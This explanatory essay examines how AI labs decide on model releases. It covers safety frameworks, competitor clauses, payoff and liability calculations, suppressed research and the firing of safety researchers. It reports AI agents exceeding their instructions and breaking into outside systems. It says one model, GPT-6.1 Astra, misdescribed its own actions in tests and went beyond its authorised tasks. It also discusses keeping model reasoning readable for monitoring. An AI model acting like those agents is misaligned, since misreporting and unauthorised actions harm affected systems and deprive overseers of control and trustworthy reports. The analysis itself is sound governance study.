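These thresholds concern only extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An office agent that deletes files could ruin many small businesses without approaching that level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union, covers smaller disasters, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

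Testers then try to find the most the model can do. OpenAI treats their result as a lower bound, because customers may later discover better ways to use the model. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. Under that approach, the specialist's colleagues would have to show that the office agent can't attack a well-defended network, rather than her having to prove that it can.

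Next, someone writes down the finding. At OpenAI, a Capabilities Report covers whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report covers the protection around it. If the company accepts the remaining risk, it also records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. Those conditions are easy to neglect but very useful to record. If the lab accepts the office agent's risk assuming customers will run it on a closed network, a product manager who later connects it to the internet should know that the approval has lapsed.

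A group that did not build the model should then recommend what to do. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which includes leaders from across the company, advises on which safeguards a model needs. Leadership can accept or reject the advice. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that management makes the final decision, which in practice belongs to the chief executive or someone he appoints.

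The table shows who acts at each step. OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August 2026, so its column may soon be outdated. The Anthropic column combines the company's long-standing division of roles with the Risk Reports it introduced in February 2026. The Google DeepMind column is based on that company's 2025 framework.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
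| Threshold | Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models | Board approves changes to the policy | The lab sets "Critical Capability Levels" |
| Tests | Risk leads under the head of safety | Frontier Red Team and other researchers | Safety researchers |
| Written finding | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Risk Reports and system cards | A safety case |
| Recommendation | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers | Safety staff and internal councils |
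| Decision | Chief executive or his appointee (**also answers for the launch**) | Chief executive (**also answers for the launch**) with the Responsible Scaling Officer | Councils of senior staff (**some also answer for products**) |
| Appeal | Board committee oversees; the board can reverse a decision | Board and the company's trust oversee | No clear route outside management |
| Record | System card and written justification | System card and Risk Report | Model card and framework report |

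At all three labs, at least one person who decides whether a model is safe enough also has to explain a late launch to investors or a parent company. Anthropic also requires approval from an officer responsible for seeing that the company follows its policy. This is a real check if the officer gains nothing from the launch. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who could understand the evidence but also had a large part in building the models.

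There are good reasons to leave the release decision with the chief executive, who has to consider both accidents and sales. Someone whose only power is to block releases will be blamed for accidents and get no credit for sales, and so has little reason to approve a release. The lab could let the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation stand unless the chief executive overrules it in writing, which keeps the chief executive's authority but requires an explanation. A designated safety lead on the project can make sure that someone has tested the complete agent, but someone more senior still has to decide whether to delay the launch.

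Appeal is the weakest step because a board committee that oversees decisions may review this one only in April, when thousands of companies are already using the agent. An appeal helps the security specialist only if it stops the launch for a short fixed time, perhaps 48 hours, while someone outside the reporting line hears her case. The lab would lose a few days whenever anyone appealed, and a few people would appeal too often.

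A manager can tell from the dates on the documents whether the release gate is working. If the safety finding was written after the release decision, somebody wrote it to justify the decision. Other bad signs are a threshold that was changed after the results came in and a project plan that allows three weeks for testing but no time to fix the problems that testing finds.

### Clauses about competitors

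OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules that take account of what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for this. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI doesn't specify the comparison, but presumably means more protective than the rival's safeguards.

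OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions, and outsiders could check only the public acknowledgement with any confidence. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The week before, 12 former employees had told a court that OpenAI's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut even more corners on safety, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

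Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A footnote in the policy's 2024 edition had already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind similarly wrote in February 2025 that its own adoption of some measures might depend on whether other labs adopted them.

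OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released something dangerous, so the first lab to do so can't use it as an excuse. Anthropic's exception can apply even when nobody has released anything. If two labs are level, neither has a significant lead, so each could carry on and truthfully cite the other as its reason. This will be the usual situation if Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is right that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

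OpenAI's wording has a different weakness. One careless lab anywhere could trigger the clause, and more labs reach the frontier every year.

### When waiting alone helps

Labs defend these clauses by arguing that pausing alone may only give rivals the lead. *The Voluntary Brake*, a commentary critical of Anthropic's change, acknowledges that if a careful company stops, others could still build the same dangerous models, with one fewer careful company at the frontier. Critics reply that every lab can cite the others as a reason not to pause. *The Voluntary Brake* argues that when a company controls its own pause, mentioning rivals in the rules makes the pause negotiable.

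Suppose labs A and B each have a dangerous model and can release it now or wait for better safeguards. If they make the same choice, they split $12 billion in sales equally. If only one releases, it gets $10 billion and the other gets $2 billion. Releasing also costs a lab $2 billion in lawsuits and lost trust. The amounts in the table are invented and are in billions of dollars.

| Lab A | Lab B | A's gain | B's gain | Harm to others if each release adds to it | Harm to others if the first release does it all |
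|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waits | Waits | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits | Releases | 2 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Releases | Waits | 8 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Releases | Releases | 4 | 4 | 20 | 10 |

If B is going to release whatever happens, A loses $2 billion by waiting. The defence is most convincing in the last column, where B's model gives attackers everything they need. A second such model does no further damage, so A would protect nobody by waiting. In the column beside it, however, A's release doubles the harm. A would still earn more by releasing, but it could no longer claim that waiting was pointless.

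The critics are right when B would wait if A did. If both wait, each lab makes $6 billion instead of the $4 billion it would make if both released, and outsiders avoid all of the harm. But each lab can make $8 billion by releasing alone, so each has a reason to suspect the other, and a clause about rivals makes that suspicion part of the rules.

Real dangers probably fall between the two columns. Instructions for making a pathogen do most of their damage the first time they get out, while an agent that breaks into computers does more damage with every customer who runs it.

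A conditional promise can also be better than an unconditional one. If lab A says it will wait exactly as long as lab B does, B has a reason to wait, which it wouldn't have if A were going to wait anyway. Labs release models every few months, so they can reward restraint and punish the lack of it. This works only if each lab can see what the other is doing, but labs keep their training schedules secret.

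*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes a more ambitious argument for staying ahead: a leading lab can start a "race to the top" by showing that responsible practices are possible, because recruits and customers then demand the same from its competitors. Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race on capabilities as well as safety, which is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are still inadequate. The payoff table omits this effect because its labs already have their models.

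### When the launch date won

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new testing procedure, which they squeezed into about a week. Staff had received invitations to a launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. One person familiar with the testing said that the company had met its requirements but hadn't done the testing in the best way.

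The model probably did not break OpenAI's rules. In the system card that August, OpenAI rated it low risk in three of its four categories of serious risk and borderline medium for persuasion, and its framework then allowed the release of a medium-risk model. However, the launch date had determined how thoroughly the testers could look for problems.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days for some evaluations that had taken months before. Testers had spent about six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some of those testing o3 had less than a week. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

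OpenAI's answer is at least partly right, because the number of days spent on testing is a poor measure of how much was tested. A program can run overnight what once took a team a fortnight. Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which said that the company could now release better models more often and needed tests that would keep up, along with occasional deeper checks. But automated tests mostly look for faults someone has already thought of. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into their work.

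Both stories rely heavily on unnamed people, several of whom disagreed with the company. Neither shows that longer testing would have prevented a particular harm. They are better evidence that testers at OpenAI in those years had to fit their work around the launch, even when they needed more time.

### When the safety findings won

In 2026 labs began to pause work, mostly after their own agents had broken into outside systems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI paused training for its next releases for two weeks that summer and kept its largest planned run on hold. Many other projects connected with its model Astra or with cybersecurity also had to wait until they met a stricter security standard. Mia Glaese, who oversees both research and safety at OpenAI, said staff could not resume such work before then, however long it took, according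 to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The largest run restarted at the end of August.

The lasting cost of OpenAI's new monitoring may matter more than the two weeks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts its computing overhead at about 20%. Few safety measures have cost so much, given the prices labs pay for chips.

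That August, Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and went several weeks without using its riskier training environments, according to its own *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in late September, after disclosing more cases of agents exceeding their instructions. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The following week it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

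GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of a lab putting test results ahead of a launch date. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had also become more persistent, which customers want from an agent on a long task, but NPR reports that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

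OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds of 2025 might not have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, because they concern what a model can do in biology, cybersecurity and AI research, and the problem with Astra was its conduct. In the same framework, OpenAI listed undermining safeguards among the problems it was still learning to measure. So Jain's "bar" was a judgement that went beyond the published thresholds, and it favoured caution. The same discretion would let a less careful head of safety approve a similar model.

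OpenAI announced its decision to hold back the model on the eve of its developer conference and a White House meeting on AI, when its rivals were also calling for a slower pace. Holding back a model was probably less embarrassing that week than at any time in 2024. The timing doesn't make the finding less genuine, but the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it got the same results in a quiet month with a competitor about to launch.

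The public record is also a poor sample, because the news doesn't cover launches that slip by four days for another test or launches that go ahead over objections nobody leaks.

### Later Astra releases

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. That was seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. Either the September pause had ended or OpenAI had already done much of the training the new models needed.

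InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both models reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model at the High level for speeding up AI research. The company responded with more monitoring and stricter filters on dangerous requests. Filters make it harder for customers to misuse the model, but they do little to stop an agent from exceeding its authority on a harmless task. To judge whether the October delay achieved its purpose, outsiders would need to see GPT-6.2's results on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

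The meaning of "Critical" seems to have changed in practice. In 2025 OpenAI committed to halting development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It first gave a model that rating in September 2026, and by mid-November anyone with a $20 subscription could use a model with that rating. This is consistent with the rule if OpenAI had by then specified adequate safeguards and put them in place. But OpenAI was also rewriting the rule during this period. In May, its governance framework still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), but by August the company had begun to replace the Preparedness Framework.

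A lab has to revise its rules as it learns, and the 2025 text was openly unfinished at the Critical level. But a lab learns most about a threshold when a model is about to cross it, which is also when a strict threshold would hurt the business most. A lab could reduce this conflict by having any weaker rule take effect only with the model after the one it is about to release.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

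On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first phase of training, from November to January. It would use the time to protect its models better against theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

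*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a further rule that Anthropic must wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

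The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical about Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training begins. Safety work is exempt from the 14-day rule, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety. Anthropic had already mentioned a postponement of "more than a month" in its October share filing, as a risk to investors. Its new products came out in September and early November as usual.

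The share filing also supports Anthropic's account, as the blogger concedes, because a company can get into legal trouble for making false statements to investors. Anthropic probably did postpone something, but it's unclear how much it gave up. Starting pretraining late wouldn't reduce revenue this quarter, but it may reduce it considerably next summer, when the model would have gone on sale. Investors clearly didn't panic at the announcement, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. But the rise is weak evidence that they like caution, because index funds had to buy the shares that afternoon for unrelated reasons.

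Anthropic may have made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If so, it accepted a four-month delay to a model it could have sold, which is a more direct loss than a six-week delay to one it hadn't begun to train.

Some critics think even a much longer delay would not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. American labs are at most about a year ahead of Chinese ones, so he thinks slowing down for that long would probably require an international agreement. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. They disagree mainly about how long it will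 take to make very capable models safe, which one company can't settle through its own release gate.

### What a two-week delay is worth

The lab with the office agent still has to decide about 1 March. Suppose waiting two weeks would cost it $100 million in sales. The security specialist thinks there is a 4% chance that the agent has a fault that would do $5 billion of damage, mostly to customers and to strangers whose computers it breaks into. Two more weeks of tests would find and fix such a fault 60% of the time. The average saving from the tests is

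0.04 × 0.60 × $5 billion = $120 million.

This is $20 million more than the delay costs, so the lab should wait if it cares equally about everyone affected. But if the lab itself would bear only a tenth of the damage, through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers, waiting saves it $12 million in damage, and it is $88 million better off launching on time. It would have to bear at least 83% of the harm for waiting to save it money overall.

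A decent chief executive may still delay the release, but then has to explain to shareholders why he gave up $88 million to protect people who mostly aren't customers. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors some legal protection if they delay, but nothing obliges them to do so every time.

The $100 million is probably too high an estimate of the cost. Some customers will buy two weeks later, and the lab saves the computing power it would have used to serve them. Sales that go to a rival are a loss to the lab but not to society, at least if the rival's agent is as good and as safe. But the 60% may be too optimistic, since testers who find a fault on the last day still have to repair it.

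### Liability and outside rules

If the lab had to pay for all the harm it caused, waiting would save it the full $120 million, so it would choose to wait. This is the usual economic argument for liability. One advantage of this approach is that nobody in government needs to understand the agent.

Under ordinary negligence law, a company pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. With the specialist's numbers, skipping the tests would be negligent, because they cost $100 million and would prevent an average of $120 million in harm. If the chance of a fault were 3%, the tests would prevent an average of only $90 million in harm, and the lab could skip them without being liable.

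Labs will expect to pay for much less than the full harm, because a victim has to show which company's agent broke into the computer and that two more weeks of testing would have made a difference. The case may also take five years. At the 20% yearly discount rate used earlier for revenue, $120 million of expected damages in five years is worth about $48 million today (if the court adds no interest), so even a lab sure of paying in full might launch on time. Liability also fails for the disasters that safety frameworks mainly address, because no lab could pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and any harm beyond what would bankrupt a lab doesn't add to its losses.

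In passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei argues that companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed an AI law, but that liability alone can't ensure safety. He also proposes a law that would make companies assess risks before training and before internal use, and would require tests by government agencies or licensed testers. Mathur reports that the law would let regulators block releases and training if they judged the risk unacceptable.

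A rule that applies to every lab also makes waiting cheaper. Suppose $80 million of the $100 million in lost sales would have gone to competitors. If they have to wait too, the delay costs the lab only $20 million. The lab still wouldn't wait voluntarily, because waiting saves it only $12 million, but the share of the harm it would have to bear for waiting to be worthwhile falls from five-sixths to a sixth. In the earlier game between labs A and B, replacing the $2 billion cost of each release with a penalty of more than $4 billion would make waiting the better choice whatever the other lab did.

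Outside rules also have drawbacks. Regulators know less about a new model than the people who built it, and a fixed waiting period delays harmless models as much as dangerous ones. Large labs can also afford compliance staff more easily than small ones. When Amodei called for compulsory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that he would face accusations of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. It is fair to suspect this of any market leader that asks for regulation, but the suspicion doesn't show that the rule is wrong.

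### Why the probabilities are rarely known

The calculation depends on the 4% chance of a serious fault, which the lab knows only roughly. If the lab has released 25 models and one had a fault this serious, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 20%. Two weeks of tests would save an average of $3 million at the bottom of that range and about $600 million at the top.

The past record is also an unreliable guide, because each new model can do things that earlier ones couldn't. Faults that testers caught did no damage, so no one learned how much they would have done. The people best placed to estimate the risk also have something at stake. The specialist may say 10% because she will get the blame for an accident, and the product manager may say 1% because he will get the blame for the delay.

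Safety frameworks partly avoid the need to estimate the probability of harm by setting thresholds for what a model can do. Testers can check whether an agent can break into a defended network more easily than they can estimate how often someone will use it for that. But a threshold rule ignores costs and treats a model just below the threshold very differently from one just above it.

For a fault that no threshold covers, the lab can work out how likely the fault would have to be for waiting to be worthwhile:

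$100 million / (0.60 × $5 billion) ≈ 3.3%.

The specialist and the product manager then only have to discuss whether the chance is above or below about 3%, and what evidence would change their minds. The specialist doesn't need to defend an exact 4%. If they can't agree, someone has to decide who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule out that it has been. Under that practice, the burden would fall on the product manager, and the agent would go on sale in mid-March.

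## Handling unwelcome findings and dissent

A security specialist can raise a bad test result at a release gate, but many unwelcome findings have nothing to do with a release. Suppose an economist at the lab with the office agent studies 400 companies that bought an earlier agent for answering customers' questions. The economist finds that these companies cut 25% of their entry-level jobs within a year, while similar companies without the agent cut 5%. The lab's lobbyists have been telling governments that the agent creates jobs.

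Her draft contains information the lab has good reason to keep secret, such as customers' names and how much they pay. It also contains a result that would merely embarrass the lab. Her risk and the lab's ability to protect its secrets both depend on whom she tells.

| Route | What protects the researcher | What protects the lab's secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | The manager's goodwill | The finding stays in the team |
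| Internal report | A dated record and readers outside her team | Only named staff can open it |
| Publication review | Written criteria, a deadline and an appeal | A reviewer removes secrets first |
| Board | Access that doesn't run through managers | Directors' duty of confidentiality |
| Outside evaluator | Permission to talk privately | The evaluator's contract, and redactions |
| Regulator | Whistleblower law, if her finding qualifies | Officials' confidentiality rules |
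| Press | Anonymity, if it holds | Her own and the reporter's discretion |

A lab that wants to protect its secrets has a practical reason to make sure its internal channels for raising concerns work, because an employee who gets a proper answer there has less reason to call a reporter.

### Inside the lab

When an economist finds that her lab's AI agent led companies to cut jobs, her manager should first ask whether she is right. The companies that bought the agent may already have been planning to cut staff. But he can also bury the finding by asking for another check each time she completes one. He can test his motives by asking whether he would have wanted the same check if she had found that the agent created jobs.

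Lawyers often dislike written reports of bad news, because anyone who sues the lab may be able to demand them. If the lab tells people to report bad news by phone instead, it will lose the finding when the researcher who made it leaves. It would do better to limit the report to named readers and have them record what they decide.

If the managers decide nothing, the researcher could approach a director. A director who receives a finding without any background will probably ask the managers about it, and they will then know who complained. Anonymity helps little when only one person in the company could have done the study.

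### Publication review

A reviewer can tell secrets from embarrassments by asking whether a passage would still be a problem if the result were flattering. Customers' names would still have to be removed, but the lab would probably publicise the job figures. Secrets are also usually easy to remove. The economist could replace names with industries and payments with percentages, and her paper would lose very little.

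Some findings are both embarrassing and dangerous, such as a method for getting a model to give instructions for making a weapon. The lab can publish that it found a fault and withhold the method until it has fixed the fault, preferably with a deadline.

Google's best-known publication dispute was about a paper's quality, which is harder for an outsider to judge. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues inside and outside Google on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from text on the web. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted it for review one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient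 and less biased. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google didn't tell her, she would agree a leaving date. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, citing an email in which she had criticised the company to colleagues, but she says that Google fired her.

Google didn't claim that Gebru's paper revealed a trade secret. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote at the time that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If that was the usual practice, Google held Gebru's paper to a stricter standard than most. A conference's reviewers accepted the paper, which was published in March 2021, although Dean's criticisms could still have been fair. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" and asked some authors to strike a positive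 tone.

Google DeepMind's later rules had more to do with competition. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that the lab had made papers harder to publish and had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" work in generative AI. Six months is about as long as a frontier model stays profitable, so the embargo makes sense as protection for trade secrets. But one employee said that the lab had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals, which would mean it withheld an embarrassing result. DeepMind said that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. Someone close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security weaknesses.

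Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. Landymore writes in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Cunningham had sent colleagues a message accusing the company of turning the team into a "propaganda arm" and discouraging research on AI's negative effects. Wired, which broke the story that December, used the milder word "advocacy". OpenAI told Wired that the team did rigorous analysis, including of where AI might cause disruption. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them, because it was putting the technology into the world. That is a good argument for doing more than publishing, but it doesn't justify withholding results. The public accounts don't seem to name any paper that OpenAI stopped, though.

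Of the reasons these companies gave, only the one for DeepMind's embargo clearly concerned trade secrets. Withholding unfavourable results can also hurt the lab, because it makes its favourable results less believable. If a lab completes 20 studies, ten of them favourable, and publishes those ten but only two of the others, 83% of its published studies are favourable. A reader who suspects this selection will discount all of them.

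A lab could give reviewers a short written list of what they may remove, and ten working days to review each paper. Someone outside the product's reporting line would hear appeals. The lab would sometimes have to let researchers publish findings it dislikes or papers that are weak. The review is going wrong if reviewers comment on a paper's tone, or if unflattering papers take much longer to approve than flattering ones.

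### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and that the agreement forbade those who signed it to disclose that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

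Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. But such a threat can keep people quiet even if no one acts on it. That summer he announced that OpenAI had removed the clauses on shares and non-disparagement so that employees could "raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* also reports that the company voided its non-disparagement terms. Those terms had done little to protect its legitimate secrets, which separate confidentiality agreements already covered.

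In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to support open criticism as long as trade secrets are protected, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

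The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other routes have failed. An employee who reveals how a model works can't take it back if she was wrong. A company could reduce the problem by setting a deadline for answering serious concerns and naming an outside body she can go to next.

### What whistleblower law covers

The letter's signatories complained that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, has since partly filled this gap. It forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific and substantial.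 If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform officers and directors at least every quarter. These requirements would have given a worried safety researcher in 2024 much of what the letter asked for, although the law doesn't protect disclosures to the press.

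This law would give the economist almost no protection. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic danger means something like a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An older California law protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is illegal, but selling software that replaces workers is legal. If her lab were publicly traded and had lied to investors about the agent, federal securities law might protect her for reporting the lie.

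Since 2016, federal law has also given people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so only to report a suspected crime or other breach of the law. The economist could therefore show customers' contracts to her lawyer for that purpose, but the immunity wouldn't cover giving them to a newspaper. European Union law can protect even people who go public about a breach of the AI Act, if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

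Regulators are starting to take an interest in how labs treat bad news. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, describing 80 incidents involving a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. A court has yet to test these allegations, but they give employees with relevant evidence an obvious official to contact.

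### Open letters and resignations

Employees who sign a letter together risk less than one who speaks alone. In July 2026 Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, and staff at other major developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. Asking for an international effort avoided the usual objection that slowing down alone only helps a company's rivals. The signatories could make this argument without revealing anything confidential.

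That September Dario Amodei and Altman both endorsed the idea of pacing. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, places their change of position after the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned publicly that AI might wipe out humanity. An outside investigation of OpenAI's agents had shaken Coxon. The letter may have helped change the two men's position, but the agents' attack on Hugging Face probably had more influence.

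Resignation letters are often vague. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in February 2026 that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but gave no example. Confidentiality may have prevented him from giving one, or he may not have had a particular case in mind. Landymore writes that such letters can also serve to clear their writers of blame and advertise a new venture, though Sharma said he hoped to study poetry.

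Zoë Hitzig's essay in the New York Times the same week was more specific. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* quotes her argument that people tell ChatGPT about their fears and relationships, and that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. Altman defended the advertisements as a way to keep access free. Hitzig moved to Anthropic, and OpenAI kept the advertisements, which have since become a business worth billions of dollars a year.

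David Robinson's October essay is worth taking seriously because he worked on OpenAI's launch reports and saw how test results reached the public. But his complaint about the company's culture is harder for outsiders to check than a claim about a particular launch.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes a subtler way for a well-meaning company to ignore criticism. Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until late summer 2026, published the letter that November and updated it on 1 December. Zarkesh argues that anyone who believes Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can then justify weakening a safety commitment that would slow it down. Employees also have a reason to think badly of competitors, because Anthropic's acceleration is harder to defend if OpenAI can be trusted.

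Zarkesh cites Anthropic's changing strategy as evidence. The company was first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to favour pushing towards AI that improves itself. A defender could reply that the world changed too, and that a company with little influence can't improve the industry. Zarkesh partly agrees, and gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for delaying its next training run and letting in outside evaluators.

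The letter warns that intelligent colleagues who share the same hopes may never ask the question that would produce an unwelcome answer. Zarkesh admits to underestimating this bias until after leaving, though the letter doesn't report that anyone suppressed a finding or punished a critic. A research manager could ask someone with no stake in the company's mission to argue against a major project, but an outsider may not know enough to do it well.

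### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Before joining the company, Korbak and Balesni had led a paper arguing that labs should preserve the notes that models write while they reason, because people can read them to see what a model is planning. In summer 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for labs to avoid designs that would hide more of this reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist. He later wrote a similar proposal and discussed it with a senior executive and a board member.

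On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to the Hindustan Times, security staff asked three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. A week later OpenAI fired all three in separate meetings at the same time.

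OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that it didn't fire them for raising safety concerns. It also says that Signal wasn't an approved channel, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the firings. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from his proposal before sharing it. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

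Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants more staff to object publicly, thinks the justifications look like pretexts because they differ. They may be, but a leak investigation can also uncover different breaches by different people. A company can also enforce a genuine rule because it wants to get rid of a critic. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to resolve, since they could have either proved a leak or cleared the researchers. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need OpenAI's written evidence and a comparison with how it treated similar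 breaches by employees who hadn't criticised it.

Google gave a similar reason in February 2021 when it fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the Ethical AI team with Gebru. It said she had moved confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. An employee who wants to prove mistreatment may need documents she isn't allowed to copy, which is another reason to have an independent person inside the company who can collect them for her.

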